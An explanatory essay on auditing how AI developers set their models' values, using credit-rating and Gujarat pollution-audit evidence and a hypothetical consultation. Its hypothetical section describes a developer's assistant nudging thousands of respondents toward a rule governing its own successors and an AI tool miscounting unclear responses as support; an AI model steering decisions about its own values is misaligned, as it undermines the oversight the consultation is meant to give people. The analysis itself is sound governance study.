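# Independent auditing of how AI values are set, and who audits the auditors

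## What is audited when an AI's values are set, and what independence means

Developers, the companies that build AI systems, also decide how those systems should behave, such as which requests a chatbot refuses, whether it offers an opinion on a moral question, and how it weighs a user's wishes against harm to someone else. Value-setting is the process of making these decisions. Developers write documents describing the behaviour they want, ask the public for views, and collect human judgments of sample answers. They also use AI systems to draft, sort and rate this material, so an AI can influence decisions about its own successors. One possible safeguard is an independent audit, in which someone outside the company examines how it reached its decisions and reports to the people who depend on them. Evidence on how to arrange such an audit comes mostly from older fields, especially accounting.

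### How developers set values today

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026. It replaced a list of separate principles with long explanations of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The company treats the document as the final authority, and all other training and instructions should agree with it. Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations, compose answers that fit it and rank possible answers. Anthropic can train later models on all of this material. Outside experts and earlier versions of Claude gave feedback on the text, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* credits several Claude models among its contributors. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, from May 2026, describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural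 groups. The company hopes these talks might inform the constitution.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published a Model Spec since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document ranks instructions by authority. A small set of hard rules applies to every user, and users can override a larger set of defaults. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI usually writes the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so part of the gap between the spec and how the models behave is deliberate.

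The Model Spec changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision on August 18, 2026, covering topics that included teenagers and false premises. Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a much larger revision, which reorganised the guidance around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI conceded that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text, and asked the public where they disagree with it. At this pace, OpenAI could replace the document before a three-month audit of it is finished.

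Developers have also run structured exercises to gather public input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), an article critical of corporate control over AI values, they invited a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles. The resulting public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than Anthropic's own. The researchers trained a model on each constitution and compared the two. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public constitution performed as well as the other or better.

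OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to a working procedure. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model, the "Model Spec Ranker", ranked the same answers based on how it interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for where the two rankings disagreed. The participants did not comment on the Spec itself. The people and the ranker agreed about 80% of the time, and their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some after internal review, and deferred or rejected others.

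In a newer experiment, AI agents deliberated in people's place. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviewed each person and then argued for that person's views among other agents, and another AI wrote the resulting policy. On the whole, the 746 human participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI, though most would rather have joined the discussion themselves. The work is Google DeepMind research, not a procedure Google uses to set its models' values. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public take part in repeated rounds of drafting, testing and criticism for AI models built under a public mandate.

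Human ratings are an older and less visible source of values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that score well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this method takes values from the opaque choices of crowdworkers, whereas anyone can read a constitution and argue with it. Ratings still have an influence, and OpenAI notes that its Model Spec Ranker had earlier trained on data related to human preferences. At Anthropic, Claude also supplies rankings, so an auditor who traces a preference to its source may find a person or another model.

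### How an AI's influence can come back to it

In a hypothetical case, a developer is revising the value document for its assistant. One proposed rule would have the assistant raise ethical concerns even when the user hasn't asked about ethics. The developer invites comments and receives 20,000 written responses.

1. Many respondents write with the help of an AI assistant, often the developer's own. Some have a view and want it in better prose. Others ask the assistant for the arguments first and form a view from its answer.
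2. At two minutes each, one person would need about 670 hours to read everything. The developer's AI tool sorts the responses instead and writes a summary, which puts support for the rule at 62%.
3. The staff who revise the value document work from the summary and adopt the rule.
4. The developer trains its next model on the revised document, partly with examples that the present model writes and ranks.
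5. The next model helps people to write their responses to the next consultation, and a tool built on it summarises them.

Suppose that 10,000 respondents used the assistant and that its suggestions moved 1,200 of them from opposing the rule to supporting it. Suppose also that 4,000 other responses were mixed or unclear, and that the tool counted 1,300 more of these as support than a careful reader would have. The summary shows 12,400 supporters. Without these two effects, it would show 9,900, or 49.5%. An auditor who only recounts the responses would correct the tool's mistake, get 55.5%, and confirm that a majority wants the rule.

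Whether the 1,200 should count as errors is open to dispute. People change their minds when they hear a good argument, and the assistant may have given them one. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues shifted their policy views under every procedure, and did so more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. The invented case is troubling because one company's model gave thousands of people a similar push at once, on a question about that model's successors, and nobody kept a record of it.

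Parts of this loop already exist. In one version of its 2025 exercise, OpenAI had a reasoning model study the disagreements, propose changes to the Model Spec and test them on the Model Spec Ranker, keeping those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the crowd. OpenAI warned that the results can vary with the underlying model, and that the ranker's earlier training probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. In a second version, a researcher drafted the changes and picked up things the automated version missed, such as that the crowd would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff reviewed the proposals in both versions, so people could interrupt the loop. But OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, so nobody knows how well the proposals matched what the participants had meant.

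The choice of model can also tilt a collective decision. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, Anthis and colleagues had agents speak for invented personas and divide a budget among four priorities. They measured a persona's influence as 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the budget it wanted and the budget the group settled on. A persona that wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got 25 for each priority would score 80. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Agents also gained influence when they wrote longer messages, were instructed to be less cooperative, or spoke later. The gap between models narrowed when the researchers repeated the test with five Gemini models. The study used simulated people and an artificial task, so it makes the worry plausible but doesn't estimate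 how far AI influence has moved any developer's actual value document.

### Audits, independence and capture

In an audit, someone other than the responsible party examines a matter against stated criteria and reports to people who rely on the findings. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates the modern history of auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. That arrangement involves the managers whose accounts are examined, the auditor, and the investors who rely on the report. When an AI's values are set, the audited party is the developer, and those who rely on the report are a scattered group that includes the people who answered the consultation, users affected by the new rule, and governments. Shareholders often get to vote on a company's auditor, but the 20,000 people who answered the consultation have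 no vote on the developer's auditor.

An auditor can establish whether the developer did what it claimed to do: whether the summary matches the responses, whether the staff followed the summary, and whether they disclosed the part that AI played. An auditor has no special authority to decide whether the assistant should raise ethical concerns unasked. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which look at an AI system's properties and capabilities, from process-oriented audits, which look at a company's governance and quality management. A process-oriented audit would examine how a rule got into the value document, while a technology-oriented audit would check whether the model follows that document. OpenAI has released a set of tests for the latter, but a model could pass every such test while following a rule based on a faulty summary.

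The accounting profession distinguishes independence in fact, which is freedom from pressures that would bias the auditor's judgment, from independence in appearance, which is the absence of ties that would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt that freedom. An auditor can have either without the other. An auditor whose sister works for the developer may judge it fairly, but outsiders would still have reason to doubt it. Another may have no visible ties to the developer but privately hope for a job there. Nobody can inspect an auditor's motives directly, so rules on independence mostly deal with observable ties, such as contracts, shareholdings, and past and future employment.

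Capture happens when an auditor or regulator comes to serve the party it is meant to check, through money, career prospects, friendship or dependence on that party's information. Even without a bribe, an auditor who relies on the developer's engineers to explain the logs, gets on well with them and wants next year's contract may gradually adopt their view of which discrepancies matter. Yet an auditor can hardly keep a complete distance. Mökander, drawing on Michael Power's book *The Audit Society*, notes that auditing presupposes operational independence but works best when both sides cooperate. Power also called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main product is comfort, which a captured auditor can supply as well as an honest one.

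### Why skill cannot replace independence

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave a definition of audit quality that shows what capture costs. Quality, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, is the joint probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

quality = P(finds the fault) × P(reports it, having found it)

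The chance of finding a fault depends largely on skill, effort and access, and the chance of reporting it depends largely on independence. Take an auditor who finds 80% of serious faults and reports half of those found. Quality is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so readers learn of two serious faults in five. Replacing this auditor with one who finds every serious fault but still reports only half raises quality to 0.5, the most that skill alone can achieve. If the original auditor instead reported 90% of the faults found, quality would rise to 0.72. Independence has a limit too, since an auditor who finds only one fault in five has a quality of 0.2 even after reporting everything found.

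People who rely on an audit mostly see clean reports, so it is more practical to ask how much a clean report should reassure them. Suppose 30% of consultations contain a serious fault and auditors never report a fault that isn't there. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a consultation with a clean report contains a serious fault.

| Chance of finding | Chance of reporting | Audit quality | Chance of a fault behind a clean report |
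|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 11% |

In real audits, nobody knows these probabilities in advance, and they are unusually hard to learn when the audit covers how an AI's values are set. A company that overstates its cash eventually fails to pay someone. It may go bankrupt or issue a restatement, which corrects its past accounts, and outsiders can then ask why the auditor approved the originals. Outsiders judge auditors in large part by such failures.

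An auditor of values can be careless or captured for years and keep a good reputation, because a wrong summary of public opinion causes no obvious failure. If true support for the new rule was 49.5%, the assistant still works, the developer still sells it, and users get used to its ethical remarks. The next consultation can't expose the error the way a bankruptcy can expose a bad financial audit, because its respondents will have spent a year or so talking to a model trained on the rule. There may not even be a settled right answer to compare the summary with. OpenAI concluded from its own exercise that the Model Spec leaves too much open for anyone to determine without bias how it applies to a given answer.

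### What the law requires at present

The law firm Cooley compares recent audit rules for AI and online platforms, none of which requires an audit of how an AI's values are set. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, but these cover compliance with a law on catastrophic risk. California and New York require developers to provide risk frameworks and reports but don't require an independent audit. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large platforms and search engines related to systemic risks, and Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems.

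Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of how they set values do not supply what the laws leave out, because neither gives an outside auditor a part in the process. Anthropic describes feedback from experts and hopes that an outside community will arise to criticise documents like its constitution. OpenAI describes public feedback and internal approval. Anthropic is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's, but for evaluating the safety of its systems.

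Proposals for stricter auditing have so far not focused on value-setting either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors free from commercial and political influence examine four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The audits would include a company's decisions about safety, which comes close to value-setting, but the paper does not name value-setting as a category. Lessons from these laws and proposals therefore apply to auditing values only by analogy.

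### What the auditor of the invented consultation must decide

The auditor, or whoever commissions the audit, has to make several decisions before reading any of the 20,000 responses. That scale is realistic, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI.

- What the audit covers. It could stop at the count, or go on to how respondents wrote their answers and what the staff did with the summary. On the figures above, this choice separates a finding of 55.5% from one of 49.5%.
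- Who appoints the auditor and who pays. Under an issuer-pays arrangement the developer would choose and pay its own judge.
- Which other dealings with the developer are acceptable, such as consulting work, shares, or a job there after the audit.
- Which records to demand. The raw responses are the obvious ones. The auditor would also want the tool's version and instructions, earlier drafts of the summary, and any record of who wrote with the assistant's help. There is also the question of whether the auditor may publish over the developer's objections.
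- Who checks the auditor. An inspector could run a backcheck, a second and usually unannounced measurement of something the auditor has already reported on, such as a random batch of responses. The inspector may need checking too, and so on without end, a problem known as the regress.
- Whether to use AI tools for the reading. A tool from the developer's own model family, meaning models that share training data, methods or ancestry, could repeat the first tool's mistakes. That would be a shared error, and the agreement between the two tools would look like confirmation. The auditor can test a tool with planted cases, faults inserted on purpose with a known answer, but has to decide how many misses are too many.

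## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay its own auditor, as companies in other industries usually do. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Credit ratings help show how much this matters, because researchers could compare ratings from before and after the agencies changed who paid them.

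### How issuers came to pay for credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale with AAA at the top. Investors use ratings to price bonds, and regulators use them to decide how much capital a bank or insurer must hold against the bonds it owns. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally sold their ratings to investors. But subscribers could share ratings with people who hadn't paid, and the agencies had trouble stopping them. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds.

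Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain S&P's rise, since it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well.

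Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before the switch to issuer-pay. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), which covers the same period, reports that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. The proposed explanation is that an issuer with a contract shares more private information with the agency.

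Both findings could be true, because an issuer that pays may be judged more leniently and also disclose more to whoever is judging it. Fuller disclosure is a reason to let a developer hire its own auditor, since the developer holds nearly all the records an auditor of values needs. That reason is weaker where a law requires the developer to open its records to an auditor chosen by someone else.

### Rating shopping and the mortgage securities

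An issuer can also get a better rating by asking several agencies for a provisional opinion and hiring the one with the most favourable answer. This practice, known as shopping, inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an equal chance of rating a bond one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low, and their errors are independent. If the issuer always picks the highest of the three, the published rating is too high in 19 cases out of 27 and too low in one. The average error is two thirds of a notch in the issuer's favour.

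Credit rating agencies notice which ratings win business. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence that agencies respond to ratings shopping by rating debt higher than its risk warrants, but argues that removing this incentive would not be enough to make ratings more accurate.

Mortgage securities made the problem much larger. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers, with the top layer paid first and usually rated AAA. A bank could redesign the layers until they earned the rating it wanted, or take the deal to another agency. Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006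 eventually lost that rating. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle federal and state claims over its ratings of these securities, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million.

The downgrades alone don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings, since the agencies, like many others, also misjudged house prices. Comparisons between kinds of debt are better evidence. Research summarised by the Review of Finance found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever kinds earned them the most. In 2005, ratings of structured finance, which includes mortgage securities, brought in 2.5 times as much revenue as ratings of corporate bonds.

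In a study that Duflo and colleagues describe, the economists Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built out of other debts. The surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the size of the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the skill to rate more accurately, at least for these securities.

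### Whether reputation keeps a paid judge honest

The rating agencies' main defence is that their business depends on investors trusting them. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which compares ratings paid for by issuers with those paid for by investors, sets out the argument that this trust is too valuable to risk for any single fee. The agencies can also argue that charging investors had failed because so many of them read ratings without paying.

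Reputation protects quality only if outsiders discover bad ratings reasonably soon and then take their business elsewhere. With mortgage securities, the bad ratings were discovered only after housing crashed, and the settlements came about a decade after many of the ratings. Moody's and S&P still dominate the industry. Former Moody's employees told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that after the company went public, it pushed them to think about revenue and market share at the expense of its reputation. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors, and found a larger gap between them when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

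The evidence on whether competition makes auditors more reliable is mixed. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third credit rating agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and S&P had long shared. As Fitch gained ground, the older agencies' ratings went up, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. One possible reason is that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, which a new competitor reduces. Another is that issuers can put more pressure on the first two agencies when they can turn to a third.

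In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the claim that competition from Fitch inflated ratings. Fitch may have grown in industries whose ratings were higher for other reasons. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. This makes it hard to blame competition for inflated ratings, but it is not evidence that competition improves them.

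Going back to charging investors wouldn't solve everything either, because investors who already own a bond lose money when an agency downgrades it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that investor-paid ratings tend to lean towards the positions of the agency's clients, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the ratings. Neither bondholders nor issuers have much reason to want a low rating, and Raymond McDaniel, then the head of Moody's, complained in a 2007 memorandum that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*).

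The same worry has returned with private ratings, which an agency shows only to the parties to a deal. An insurer that holds a privately rated loan can often set aside less capital if the rating is high, so it may want a generous rating as much as the borrower does. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, warned of a systemic risk from American insurers seeking favourable ratings from small agencies. Outsiders can't easily compare private ratings with how the loans later perform, which weakens the check that reputation is supposed to provide.

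Audits of values resemble private ratings in this respect, because a wrong summary of a consultation rarely leads to a visible failure. They also have no obvious group of readers who would pay for them. Each of the 20,000 people who answered the invented consultation would gain only a little from an honest audit, and hardly any would pay for one if they could read the report for free.

### The Gujarat experiment

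Credit ratings show the harm a bad payment arrangement can do, but not whether a better one would work. The best evidence on that comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. In the part of the system Duflo and colleagues studied, a plant hires a private auditor, who visits in three different seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

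The rules were fairly strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

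With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a new arrangement on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions over two years. They placed 233 plants under the new arrangement at random and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
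- Staff from engineering colleges carried out unannounced backchecks on a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Half of these visits came within 10 days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

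Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some of the plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard.

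Under the new arrangement, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new arrangement had merely attracted more honest auditors. Some misreporting remained, as auditors under the new arrangement still put 39% of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

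Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audit visits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator usually reserved closure warnings and power cuts for plants far above the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour when the plants expected someone to act on them. Nobody is currently required to act on a report that criticises how a developer set its AI's values.

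### What the experiment says about payment

The experiment cannot show what payment from a pool would achieve by itself, because random assignment, the flat fee and the backchecks all began together and the study was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can look for someone lenient. Without backchecks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and skip the measurements, or take a side payment from the plant. If plants still do the hiring, backchecks alone do little to stop an auditor from wanting a reputation for leniency.

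Paying auditors for accuracy started a year after the rest of the new arrangement, so its effect can be partly separated from the others. When it began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old arrangement, after allowing for trends. But every auditor working under the new arrangement moved to accuracy pay at the same time, so this result relies on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks helped on their own. Auditors who had recently had an unexpected backcheck at a plant under the old arrangement reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

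Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more, so on average the increase didn't cover an honest auditor's extra costs. They estimated the reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Accuracy was also easier to check than it would be in an audit of how AI values are set. Two competent teams sampling the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two careful readers may disagree over whether a rambling response supports a rule. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work better for counting clear responses than for judging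 unclear ones.

### What the Illinois law leaves to the developer

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on catastrophic risk on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Later laws will probably use the law's audit clause as a model.

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to "annually retain a third party", so the developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

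These restrictions would stop a developer from hiring an auditor that owns shares in it or promising a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still pay the agreed fee for a critical report and hire someone else the following year. The audit section sets no minimum fee or fixed term, and it doesn't require a state agency to approve the auditor or the developer to change auditors after some years. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". The term presumably doesn't include the audit fee itself, since the clause allows one, but it's less clear whether the hope of ten more years of fees would count.

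The clause does make conflicts of interest easier to see. The auditor's report must list the people involved, disclose any conflicts they have and explain how the auditor manages them. However, the Act's penalties fall on developers, and none applies to an auditor who files a careless or dishonest report. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, with revenue just over $500 million a year, the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of revenue.

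Gujarat's old system was stricter than the Illinois law in some ways, with regular certification and a three-year limit, and it still produced false reports on a large scale. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the Illinois law covers only a few large AI companies, which journalists and researchers watch closely. An auditor's reputation may therefore matter more there than it did among Gujarat's textile plants. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors have a better reason to protect their reputations in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

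Under Section 18 of the Act, the state's emergency management agency charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. Legislators could have used a similar levy to pay for the audits and had the agency choose the auditors.

### Other ways to appoint and pay an AI auditor

A pooled fund is the closest match to the Gujarat arrangement. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this at $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

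Whoever runs the fund would then have leverage over the auditor. The best objection is that contributors could still influence those people. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money, but companies that contribute voluntarily could threaten to stop. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a fund supported by the audited companies would stay independent of them.

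A regulator could assign auditors without running a fund by sending the developer an auditor's name and a fixed bill. Leverage over the auditor would then shift to the regulator, which controls future assignments, and a captured regulator could reward leniency as easily as a developer can. Random assignment from a list of qualified firms limits this danger, but each new auditor needs time to learn how a company keeps its records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where this takes a long time. That probably applies to a developer that revises its value document every few months.

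A public body could also do the audits with its own staff. The developer would have little financial hold over it, since it would have no contract to lose, but legislators and ministers would control its budget and appoint its leaders. People who favour private verification usually object that government agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it. A stronger objection to public audits of values is that governments have their own interest in what a widely used AI tells people about politics, so a public auditor could become a way of pressing a developer to change the rules themselves. Restricting the audit to whether the developer followed its own stated process would help, though an official could still choose which consultations to examine most closely.

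In several American proposals, government-licensed private verifiers would compete for developers' business. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes the idea, calls them independent verification organisations. Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far the idea has spread. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that also report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed.

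Supporters see such verifiers as an improvement on companies judging themselves. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) in favour of the FRONTIER Act's approach points out that the organisations building the models now also decide what counts as passing a test. Competing verifiers could also update their methods faster than a legislature can. But the Institute for Law & AI objects that the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier. This would recreate the main weakness of credit ratings. The government could take away a lenient verifier's licence, so the developer wouldn't have all the leverage. How well this deterred leniency would depend largely on how often the licensing authority repeated verifiers' work to check it.

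A further difficulty is that testing an AI's behaviour may not reveal how its values were set. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, compares verification to crash-testing a product and contrasts it with auditing whether a company kept its word. Crash-testing the assistant in the invented case would show how it raises ethical concerns with users, but not that the rule behind this behaviour rested on a miscounted consultation.

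The Institute for Law & AI would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has its own reason to examine the developer carefully. In another article, the institute cites car insurers, which have run safety training and used devices that monitor driving to reduce their losses. A developer could still shop for a cheap policy, but an insurer that won its business by being lenient would lose money when something went wrong.

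The usual objection is that insurers can't yet judge these risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether customers have the safeguards they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security. Some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

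Even a well-informed insurer would have little reason to audit value-setting. A company that loses money because of a chatbot can sue, but nobody files a claim because an AI tool counted 1,300 unclear responses as support for a rule. Without claims, the insurer loses nothing by ignoring the error. Insurance may work for accidents and misuse, but it seems poorly suited to auditing how values are set.

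Philanthropy is the remaining option, and it already pays for much of the work on AI auditing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI, a new institute, had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million to support 14 staff for two years. Its funders include foundations, individuals and an AI insurance company. The developer has no financial hold over an auditor funded this way, but the donors do, and they may have strong views about AI or investments in it. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies, though not from executives. These employees may want more accountability, as the institute's founder says, but an outsider could still question the institute's independence.

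Koivula and Tlaie object that philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce to support auditing on a large scale. It also doesn't oblige a developer to cooperate. A donor could pay someone to audit the invented consultation, and the developer could still refuse to hand over any responses. Charitable money might still be useful for rechecking other auditors' work, or for a first trial before any law exists.

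### What a renewed contract is worth in the invented case

Suppose that the developer's auditor makes a profit of $100,000 on each yearly audit and could expect four more audits if all goes well, worth $400,000 altogether. The auditor discovers that the 62% figure is badly wrong. After a report that confirms the figure, the developer would renew the contract with a probability of 90%. After a critical report, the probability would be 30%. Confirming the false figure is therefore worth

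(0.9 − 0.3) × $400,000 = $240,000

to the auditor. Against this stands the chance of exposure. If exposure would cost the auditor $2 million in lost business and penalties, but there is only a 2% chance of it, the expected cost is $40,000. The false report pays by $200,000. The chance of exposure would have to reach 12% before honesty paid better.

Suppose that a pool pays the same fee but assigns the auditor's future work at random, and that an inspector backchecks 20% of audits and catches 80% of the false reports among them. A favourable report no longer brings in extra business, so the $240,000 gain disappears. The chance of exposure rises to 16%, ignoring the small chance that someone else discovers the error, and the expected cost of a false report rises to $320,000. The table shows the effects of payment and backchecks separately, which the Gujarat experiment could not do.

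| Who chooses and pays | Backchecks | Gain from a false report | Expected cost | Net result for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | $240,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 gain |
| Pool | None | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 loss |
| Developer | 20% of audits | $240,000 | $320,000 | $80,000 loss |
| Pool | 20% of audits | $0 | $320,000 | $320,000 loss |

With these numbers, either change is enough to make lying unprofitable, but neither is very secure alone. If the pool pays and nobody checks, the developer could make lying profitable again by offering any favour worth more than $40,000, such as a consulting contract. If the developer pays and an inspector checks, the result depends on how much exposure would cost the auditor. If it cost $500,000 instead of $2 million, the expected cost of lying would fall to $80,000, and a false report would be profitable again. With both changes in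 place, the auditor would still expect to lose $80,000 by lying, even at that lower cost of exposure.

How much an auditor would lose if its leniency were exposed is the most uncertain part of the calculation. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, collapsed after its client did, but no auditor has yet lost its business over a misread public consultation. Assigning auditors at random from a pool removes the reward for leniency, however large or small that loss would be.

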